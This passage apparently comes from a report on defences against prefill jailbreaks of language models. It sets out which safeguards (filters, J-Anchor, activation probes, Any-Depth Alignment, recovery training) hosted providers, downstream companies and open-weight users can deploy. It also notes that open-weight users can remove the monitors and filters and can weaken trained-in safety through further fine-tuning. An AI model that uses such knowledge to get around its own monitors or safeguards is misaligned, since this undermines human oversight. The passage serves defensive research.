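The provider of a hosted model can use all these defences, and can also stop accepting prefills. A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model can filter requests and replies or change the prompt, but J-Anchor and the probe checks need the model's activations, which the service may not expose. The written version of Any-Depth Alignment needs only text, so it could still work if the service lets the company start a new assistant turn partway through a reply.

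Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the monitors, interval checks, activation changes and filters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation and recommend it for models that operators run on their own servers. Prefill awareness and the effects of recovery training stay in a downloaded model's weights, but the user can weaken them with further training.
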